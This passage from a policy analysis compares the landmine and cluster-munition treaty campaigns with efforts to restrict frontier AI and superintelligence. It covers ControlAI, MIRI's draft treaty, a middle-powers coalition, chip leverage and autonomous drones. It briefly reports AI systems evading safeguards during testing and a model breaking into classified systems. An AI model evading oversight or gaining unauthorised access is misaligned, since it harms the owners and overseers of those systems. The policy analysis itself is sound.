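The statement may have made these bills easier to propose, but its influence is hard to separate from that of ControlAI, which had already been working with Sobel.

### ControlAI and the legislators

ControlAI briefs legislators one at a time on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asks them to sign a public statement. It began the briefings in Britain in late 2024, with about three staff working on them and no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, 93 of them from Westminster and the rest from the devolved legislatures. Of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign, nearly half signed after the meeting.

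These figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they relied partly on its data. They also counted at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters over roughly the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers decide whether a country negotiates a treaty, so this gap probably matters more than how fast ControlAI recruits parliamentarians.

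The campaign has also led to some activity in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026, Sobel and eleven co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also credits its work with prompting hearings in the Canadian Parliament (*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, 2026).

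ControlAI asks for different things in different countries. Its British statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but does not mention a ban. In Canada, its *Campaign Statement* says the government should negotiate an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence. Supporters of the Canadian statement include Liberal and Conservative MPs, several senators, and Martin Champoux on behalf of Bloc Québécois MPs. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) combines the two groups into a coalition of more than 150 lawmakers who want "binding limits, up to a ban", but an unknown share of them have endorsed only binding regulation.

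Members of Congress helped the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. But the Pentagon had little use for blinding lasers by then, while governments expect a great deal from AI. No British minister has publicly questioned the government's policy on superintelligence the way Hilary Benn questioned its policy on cluster munitions in a letter that was leaked.

### No failed talks to leave

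The failure of the CCW negotiations helped the landmine campaigners who left them. The talks had made governments state their positions, so Canada knew in 1996 that more than 40 of them supported a ban. Norway had a similar but shorter list ten years later. Weak results in the CCW also gave both countries a reason to act at once.

Governments have never tried to negotiate a treaty limiting frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not restrict the technology itself. A coalition would therefore have to persuade its members that a treaty was needed, and then write one without years of expert drafts to work from.

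A campaign for a treaty on frontier AI would have one advantage over the campaign against autonomous weapons, because nobody could accuse it of abandoning existing talks. Governments feared that accusation when they considered leaving the CCW. But opponents of a frontier AI treaty can attend one meeting after another, none of which has the power to start negotiations, so they do not have to block anything in front of other governments, the way Russia did in Geneva in November 2026.

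### What the existing forums can decide

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies and campaigners | Voluntary declarations and pledges | Nobody can stop others from signing, but anyone can refuse to sign |
| G7 | Seven large, rich democracies and the EU, plus guests | Joint declarations that bind nobody | Any of the seven |
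| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, companies, researchers and campaigners | An exchange of views | Nobody needs to, because it does not negotiate |

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Switzerland will host the next one. Their most concrete result on dangerous AI came from Seoul in 2024, when leading companies each promised to set their own thresholds for when a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. The host strongly influences the agenda, and Global Partners Digital complained that India was too close to the industry and that its summit covered almost every topic related to AI. With so many discussions at once, campaigners struggled to build a coalition around any of them.

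The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. They had lunch with the heads of AI companies and adopted nine declarations, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The AI commitments it describes mostly concern children's safety. The leaders also discussed sharing reports of AI incidents, but their declarations did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's scheme for AI developers to report on how they manage risks.

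A dispute over American power overshadowed the meeting. The Trump administration, acting alone, had just used export controls to force Anthropic to take its latest models offline, which no international forum could have done. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reported that President Macron of France was glad American officials recognised the danger of such models but called the move "strictly nationalist". Five days after the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the United States to lead on AI safety.

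The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up the year before as a "non-negotiating format" (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). It meets for two days a year, gets no money from the UN's regular budget, and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij want it to prepare a "roadmap" with annexes that governments could negotiate, including a common way to test frontier models.

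A scientific panel reported to the Geneva session, but its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. In consultations before the session, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity as the most important subject, while most other groups put safety first. Many of the governments a coalition would need are therefore more worried about being left out of AI than about AI becoming too powerful.

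The General Assembly has more power than the Dialogue it created. It could vote to open treaty negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons, and the United States could not veto the decision. In September 2026 President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States would probably boycott such talks or try to weaken them.

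Both leading AI powers are also building their own groups. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals. At its summit in June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring rapid growth of AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Looking for a champion

On 16 June 2026, while the G7 leaders were at Évian, policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss a coalition of "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China. Several thought Canada could lead it. The idea drew on a January speech at Davos in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together. One adviser complained that little had followed from the speech. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety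 guardrails* reported the discussion under rules that kept most speakers anonymous.

The same adviser said that if Carney announced he wanted to pause AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the necessary chips. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The adviser saw Canada's weakness as a reason to build a coalition, but a coalition of countries with few chips would still have little direct control over frontier development. By contrast, when Canada launched the Ottawa Process, it had mines of its own that it could offer to give up.

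An advocate who had recently visited California said many people at the leading AI companies were "very concerned" about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to act, because they did not trust the American government to do so in good faith. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report, said Canada and its allies could help make AI development safer.

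Carney's position has been more cautious. At Évian he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. In September he signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland started. Its signatories want companies to test models before releasing them and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

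The first name on the call is Jonas Gahr Støre, now Norway's prime minister, who as foreign minister in 2006 announced the conference that began the Oslo Process. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries include Kenya and South Africa as well as Germany and Singapore, so support extends beyond rich Western states. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

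The call looks like the start of a core group, though not yet one that wants a ban. Unlike the Oslo Declaration, it sets no deadline, proposes no prohibition and doesn't invite states to negotiate. At least three of its signatories, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands, had also joined Pax Silica in June, and they may not want to choose between the two.

Canada and Norway signed another declaration together on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish all but sensitive findings. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, which should give the governments access to technical knowledge they lack, but also makes the group unlikely to move towards banning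 what some of these companies are trying to build.

Canada's stated policy is to support testing, shared standards and perhaps a new institution. Carney has not adopted the ban that ControlAI's Canadian supporters want, or offered to host treaty talks.

Norway may be the more likely champion. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It also funded Camelli and de Mooij's study of the UN Dialogue, as it once funded research on cluster munitions. Burnham instead wants to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20. That group includes the United States, China and Russia, and all its members would have to consent.

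A summit on AI safety in Barbados ended two days after the autonomous weapons talks. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's declaration was mainly about investment in AI for developing countries.

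A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that middle powers form a coalition and pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own competitive frontier models. That would reduce their dependence on the United States and China, and might give them more say over safety rules. But it would also add another competitor to the race that the campaigns want to stop, whereas the governments that led the Ottawa and Oslo Processes were giving up a weapon.

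### How the campaigns compare with the landmine campaign

Landmine survivors spoke for themselves in the treaty negotiations, whereas scientists, policy specialists and professional advocates lead the AI campaigns. AI has already harmed some people, and the UN's scientific panel documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental illness. People harmed by AI could testify for the Red Lines call, which covers manipulation and harm to children. They would be less useful witnesses for a ban on superintelligence, which would not have prevented the harm they suffered.

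The best witnesses for a ban may be people who work on frontier AI. The retired American commanders who spoke out against mines in 1996 were credible because they knew the weapon and had nothing to gain. AI researchers who warn against superintelligence have similar authority, and some have signed the Red Lines call. But the ones the advocate met in California were speaking privately, so governments can't cite them.

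The campaigns have better field evidence now than when they began. The leaders who signed the September call wrote that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

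Such incidents are good evidence that frontier AI is dangerous and hard to control, but not that superintelligence would escape control altogether. Governments can accept all of this evidence and still conclude that better testing is enough. The study of unexploded submunitions in Lebanon was so damaging because it refuted the specific claim that the M-85 was reliable. The equivalent for AI would be a model that passed all the required tests and then caused a disaster. The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

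The landmine campaign also had one demand, a total ban, which its member groups pursued in their own ways, while the AI campaigns and the governments closest to them have several demands.

| Who is asking | What they want |
|---|---|
| Red Lines call | Prohibitions to be defined later, agreed by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists and the public support going ahead |
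| ControlAI in Britain | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| ControlAI in Canada | A negotiated international ban on superintelligence, with verification |
| Governments' call of September 2026 | Testing, common standards and possibly a new institution |

A vague demand is easier to sign, which probably helped the Red Lines call attract both Chinese scientists and employees of American companies. The Oslo Declaration was also vague about what the ban would cover, but it did commit governments to a ban. On frontier AI, even the most active governments have not agreed to prohibit anything.

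They have chosen to manage the technology instead, as the CCW did with its landmine rules in 1996. Like those rules, a testing regime could legitimize what it regulates by making it seem acceptable to keep building stronger models as long as they pass. But testing would also give governments three things that a ban on superintelligence would need and a ban on landmines could do without: trained inspectors, access to the companies, and some agreement on how to measure what a model can do.

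## A superintelligence ban without the United States and China

Researchers have drafted two different treaties to stop the development of superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would start with an agreement between the United States and China and bring in other countries later. Another proposal would start with middle powers, which would put pressure on the United States and China until they joined. The middle-powers proposal is the closer test of whether the Ottawa and Oslo method could work for frontier AI, because the countries in those processes also went ahead without the great powers.

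### MIRI's draft: starting with the two leaders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The main limit is on training, the automated process that produces a model. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone. This is a strict limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, and by that year companies had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the limit.

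Governments could enforce such a limit because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Members would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A cluster just under the limit would therefore need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²².

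That margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the same sixteen chips could do in about four weeks what takes two years now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or greatly reduce the computing needed to train it. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

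The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that decides unanimously, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, had proposed a council of fifteen states that took most decisions by majority. The later draft gives each country a veto because a halt that either one rejected would be worth little. Supporters of a landmine ban, by contrast, left the Geneva talks to escape vetoes.

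Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions on any that pursued superintelligence. As a last resort, the draft permits narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and help remove its capacity to build superintelligence, whereas a country that leaves the landmine treaty can buy mines without limit.

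The draft's main weakness is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and President Trump's rejection of international control of AI in September 2026 suggests that the US position has changed little since. MIRI suggests reaching an agreement in stages. The two governments could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

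### The middle-powers proposal: starting with everyone else

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) explains why other countries might not want to wait for the United States and China. In a race to superintelligence, a middle power may have no better option than to side with one superpower and hope, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy works only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rival, and then respects its ally's independence.

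The same team's middle-powers proposal is meant to give these countries another choice. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, joining would place little burden on a government and would not provoke a superpower. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada could easily meet the economic one, but they have only about a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would need large developing countries as well. By contrast, the landmine treaty needed ratification by any forty countries to take effect.

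Members would accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft. They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed red lines the members had agreed in advance, they would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. All members would take each step together, so that the target knew what to expect and could not easily single out one country for retaliation.

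The proposal predicts that this pressure will grow with membership, because each new member leaves the countries outside worse off. Eventually a superpower might join to turn the coalition against its rival, which would then face isolation from nearly every other country. This is plausible only if the coalition can already seriously damage a superpower's AI programme. The members' own promise not to build superintelligence would add very little to the pressure.

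### Why counting signatories misleads

A ban on superintelligence faces what economists call a weakest-link problem, because one determined developer could defeat its purpose even if everyone else held back. A partial ban on mines, by contrast, still prevents some casualties.

Let p be the chance that developers in a particular country build superintelligence over some period if that country stays outside a ban. If the chances are independent, the risk that somebody succeeds is one minus the chance that everybody fails:

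risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The product covers every country outside the ban. Suppose two leading countries have p = 0.5 each and a hundred others have p = 0.001 each. The chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.23, so the risk is about 77 per cent. For comparison, suppose two large users of mines cause 500 casualties a year each and a hundred small users cause one each. All these numbers are invented, and the table assumes that members keep their promises.

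| Who joins the ban | Mine casualties a year | Chance that somebody builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,100 | 77% |
| The hundred others | 1,000 | 75% |
| One leader | 600 | 55% |
| One leader and the hundred others | 500 | 50% |
| Both leaders | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone | 0 | 0% |

Even with a hundred members, a superintelligence treaty lowers the risk by only two percentage points in this example, partly because the example places nearly all the danger in two countries. It does the same for mines, but in reality many more countries made mines, and many of those that used them were neither rich nor powerful. Frontier AI is much closer to the example. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States and China.

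The formula also makes the value of joining depend on who else has joined. The hundred small countries prevent a hundred mine casualties whether or not others join. In the superintelligence column, they lower the risk by two points if both leaders stay out, but by nearly ten if both are in. A leader lowers it by about 23 points if it joins alone and by about 45 if it joins after its rival. A process that starts with small countries therefore begins when their restraint reduces the risk least, and each leader has a reason to wait for the other.

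### How well does the formula hold?

The chances are not independent, because both leaders face many of the same technical unknowns. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods can produce superintelligence at all, and that if they can, both leaders will succeed. Each leader still has a p of 0.5, but the combined risk is 50 per cent instead of 75. It stays at 50 if only one leader joins a ban, so the ban would achieve nothing except perhaps delay.

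A country's decision to stop can also change the chances elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese pact without global enforcement would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI also warns that researchers might move to countries outside the ban. If one leader joined and the other's chance rose from 0.5 to 0.75 as a result, the risk would be back at 77 per cent. If both leaders joined and each of the hundred others rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the risk would be 63 per cent instead of 10. MIRI's draft starts with the two countries that matter most, but it also has many provisions about the others because of these risks.

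One leader's restraint could instead reduce the other's p, because a government that no longer feared losing a race might let its developers slow down.

The formula also treats superintelligence next year the same as superintelligence in fifteen years, although MIRI's main purpose is to gain time for research on how to keep such systems under control. These percentages might therefore understate the value of a coalition that only slowed the United States and China.

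The middle-powers proposal depends on the coalition being able to lower p for countries outside it. In the example, the hundred members would have to cut each leader's chance from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent to reduce the risk as much as one leader's joining would. They could try withholding chips and machines, closing their markets, or stigmatising the research.

### Control of the chip supply chain

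Companies in a few middle powers supply AI hardware that neither the United States nor China can quickly replace. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need.

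*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by cutting off supplies, but expects the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a few years. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the same pattern for export restrictions in general. They hurt immediately because buyers cannot approve new suppliers fast enough, but over time they encourage stockpiling, subsidies and rival industries. A cut-off would also leave the superpowers with the chips and chipmaking machines they already had. Refusing to service the machines might have a quicker effect, since ASML's customers depend on its engineers for skills learned only on the job.

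Supply controls would affect the two leaders differently. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, at American request, so the coalition can't threaten to withhold them. It could cut off the older equipment that China still buys, but this would widen the American lead, lowering one leader's p and possibly raising the other's.

The best evidence about whether such control gives a middle power influence comes from talks between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop ASML selling some of its less advanced machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments to find out whether ASML had strengthened the Dutch position. The two governments made a deal in January 2023, but Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping machines for a year, and China's share of the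 company's sales doubled to 29 per cent. This delay is weaker evidence of Dutch influence than it seems, because the officials said that much of it was part of the agreed timetable, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after Washington learned how much ASML was shipping.

The former American officials said they had held back mainly because President Biden valued alliances, and several thought they should have pushed harder. None gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason. They could have used the foreign direct product rule at any time, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. An administration that cares less about alliances would have less reason for restraint.

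This evidence is indirect, because the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from the United States, and several countries acting together might have worried American officials more. But Dylan draws a sensible general test from the case. A middle power has real leverage if the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, would suffer more than the supplier if the supply stopped, and could not make the supplier back down by escalating. ASML clearly meets only the first condition.

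The company would also lose far more than most members of a coalition. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) puts Europe's share of its 2025 revenue at less than one per cent. Almost all the rest came from Asia and the United States. A ban on exports to countries outside the agreement could ruin ASML, the most valuable listed company in Europe, unless its Asian customers' governments joined too.

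In 2026 the Dutch have gone further in the same direction, lobbying American legislators to protect ASML's exports rather than threatening to cut them off. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, Washington would claim control over any machine with a single American component. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he would appeal directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH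 Act and ASML* (2026).

### Market access and stigma

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, allows the EU to answer economic pressure with limits on services, public contracts and investment, where American companies have a great deal to lose. On 17 January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with extra tariffs of 10 per cent until the United States could buy Greenland, according to ECFR's *Keep ice cool* (2026). He withdrew the threat within days, and Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) partly credits the instrument's deterrent effect.

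That may be right, but talk of a compromise over Greenland was circulating around the same time, and Chatham House itself thought the balance of economic power still favoured Washington. OSW, a Polish research institute, reported that the European Commission and the main member states apart from France saw the EU's economic weapons mostly as bargaining chips. They were cautious even when a member state's territory was at stake, and would probably be more cautious about a danger that many of them still consider speculative.

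A ban on importing AI services would reduce American and Chinese developers' revenue, but a government that expected superintelligence to be decisive could replace the money. The coalition's members would also lose the services. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) discusses the view of one critic, Leicht, that middle powers' own regulations never did much to restrain frontier development and that using them for this purpose is now counterproductive. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more positive about regulation in general, noting that large American technology companies have changed their behavior because they need access to the European market. Closing a market may therefore be a good way to make companies test their models but a poor way to stop them from building stronger ones.

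The effect of stigma is harder to judge. Stigma against landmines worked best where armies had little use for them, whereas the leaders in AI expect enormous benefits from it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence in general will fail against superintelligence, because too many powerful people will believe that winning the race would give them unlimited wealth and power. If so, the escalating penalties in the middle-powers proposal would also fail unless they physically prevented the work. But this is an assumption about what future leaders will believe, and stigma might work better on researchers. If only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, widespread refusal among them to do so could lower p in both countries at once.

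### Retaliation

Members would also have to expect the United States to retaliate. Brookings thinks Washington might object even to a much milder project in which middle powers built some AI capacity of their own. Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security ties to discourage countries from taking part. Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their place in the supply chain as leverage at all.

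Most of the countries that a coalition would need have already joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* lists Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and India among the signatories and reports that Taiwan supports the initiative. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, stating that governments cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Whether the department sent the letter does not seem to be publicly known. An agreement to cut off American AI companies' supply of chips would directly conflict with those expectations.

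Taiwan is in the hardest position because it makes the advanced chips that the United States and China need most for AI, and it depends on the United States for protection against China.

Under the proposal, members would respond to retaliation by acting together and sharing the cost. A critic objected online that Washington could still offer each member a separate deal, and that leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept huge economic losses to get it. Amadori, who worked on the proposal, agreed that the first point was a good one and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. To the second, Amadori replied that this was why the proposal included self-defence. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so attacking them would be extraordinarily dangerous. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also finds that a nuclear threat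 by middle powers to deter AI development would be "exceedingly shaky", because the red lines would be vague and the only penalty would be irreversible.

Amadori thought the coalition would hold only if its governments believed that even the best outcome of a race would leave them at a superpower's mercy. Forethought, a research organisation, offers them a less frightening plan. It also expects superintelligence to leave middle powers far behind, but it suggests that they help the United States beat China and bargain for a share of the benefits. US allies would find this much easier than joining an embargo against the United States.

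The supply chain is the strongest of the three sources of pressure. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands acted together, they could probably slow the United States and China for a few years. As of 2026, none of them has shown any sign of considering this.

### What kind of treaties are these?

Neither design is much like the landmine treaty, whose members gave up their own weapons and imposed no penalties on countries that kept theirs. MIRI's draft begins with the United States and China, which the Ottawa Process went ahead without. It takes its central prohibition from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections from nuclear and chemical arms control. MIRI has called it a non-proliferation agreement, but *The Coalition* instead compares it to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology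 from spreading, while this draft would also stop the countries that are ahead. It would combine a bilateral arms control agreement between the leaders with non-proliferation measures against everyone else.

The middle-powers proposal begins like the Ottawa Process, with willing governments going ahead on their own. It then becomes a sanctions regime with a claimed right to use force. There was little alternative, because countries without frontier developers have almost nothing of their own to give up. Without the sanctions, it would be a true Ottawa-type treaty, but in the worked example it would reduce the risk only from 77 per cent to 75 per cent.

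## Which conditions differed

The campaign against autonomous weapons has followed the landmine campaign closely. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) lists four reasons that scholars give for the landmine campaign's success: a broad coalition with strong leaders, constant publicity, arguments based on the existing law of war, and UN meetings where campaigners could lobby governments. Horowitz and Macdonald found all four in the newer campaign, which also involved some of the same people.

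Horowitz and Macdonald still expected a ban on autonomous weapons to be harder to achieve, for three reasons. Governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. No such weapon had yet caused casualties that could shock the public. And armies would be wary of giving up something that might prove valuable, which they thought was potentially the most important reason. Nine years later there is evidence on all three. The table adds great-power opposition and verification, and extends the comparison to cluster munitions and frontier AI.

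| Condition | Landmines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to those who would give it up | Small, except in places like Korea | Moderate | High and rising | Very high, for business as well as armies |
| United States, Russia and China | Stayed out | Stayed out | US and Russia oppose binding rules; China would ban only a very narrow class | US rejects international control; China is building its own organisation |
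| What a ban has to define | A device | A device, partly by number and weight | A function that software can add to many weapons | A level of capability |
| Victims | Thousands, in hospital records | Hundreds in Lebanon alone | Three civilians reported killed, on evidence from one side of a war | Some harm from existing systems; the main danger is a forecast |
| What an inspector could check | Stocks and minefields | Stocks and the design of each munition | Wreckage, and software if the owner allows it | Chips, data centres and large training runs |

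### Military value

Horowitz and Macdonald argued that by the 1990s newer technology could protect a border or slow an attacker about as well as mines, with Korea as a possible exception. They were less sure how useful autonomous weapons would be, since these might help against swarms of missiles or keep working when radio links failed. The war in Ukraine has removed much of the doubt about their usefulness.

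One reason an army might want autonomous weapons is jamming. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio, and the drone may be lost if the enemy blocks the signal. A drone that finds its own target does not need the signal. Blanchard adds that autonomous weapons could make up for a shortage of soldiers and that an army can afford to lose cheap ones.

The technology has moved quickly. In March 2025 *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote it, told the journalist Scott Nover that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". A year later, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using Bumblebee drones, which can recognise a target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's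 *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). The drones come from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing autonomous versions of its Molniya attack drone at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. By early July, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash was describing their use there as widespread (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. Officially, Ukraine does not field such systems and supports a human role in the use of force. If it is testing them despite that policy, the military incentive must be strong.

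Full autonomy is still rare, however. Both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only at the end of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported a statement by Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov that drones make 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, but that figure includes drones of every kind. Fibre-optic drones also avoid jamming, because they trail a cable that carries the pilot's signal. Their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard has risen from about a fifth to 70 per cent, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. They give an army some of the benefit of autonomy while keeping a person in control, although the cable limits their range and each drone still needs a pilot.

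The case for autonomy is strongest in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including among civilians. But the Octopus targets drones, so a treaty banning only weapons that target people would not affect it.

The United States is reorganising its forces around drones. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, it would be the country's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs American forces. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal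 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will bring together drone operations in general, so its creation does not prove that the United States will let weapons choose their own targets. But it will give unmanned weapons a senior commander to argue for them, which landmines never had.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* gives an example of why American planners want to remove people from the front. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. China reveals less about its programmes, but the narrow ban it proposes suggests that it wants few limits on them.

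Horowitz and Macdonald's argument about military value is therefore stronger now than when they made it. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders wrote in a letter that mines were "not essential". A similar letter about autonomous weapons would be much harder to write today. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely.

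### Commercial value

A government that gave up landmines had to overrule its generals and perhaps a few manufacturers. Limits on frontier AI would also affect investors, the companies that build the models, and everyone who hopes to use better ones. MIRI's draft agreement would reduce the effect by letting people keep using existing models, but companies and governments are spending heavily in expectation of future ones.

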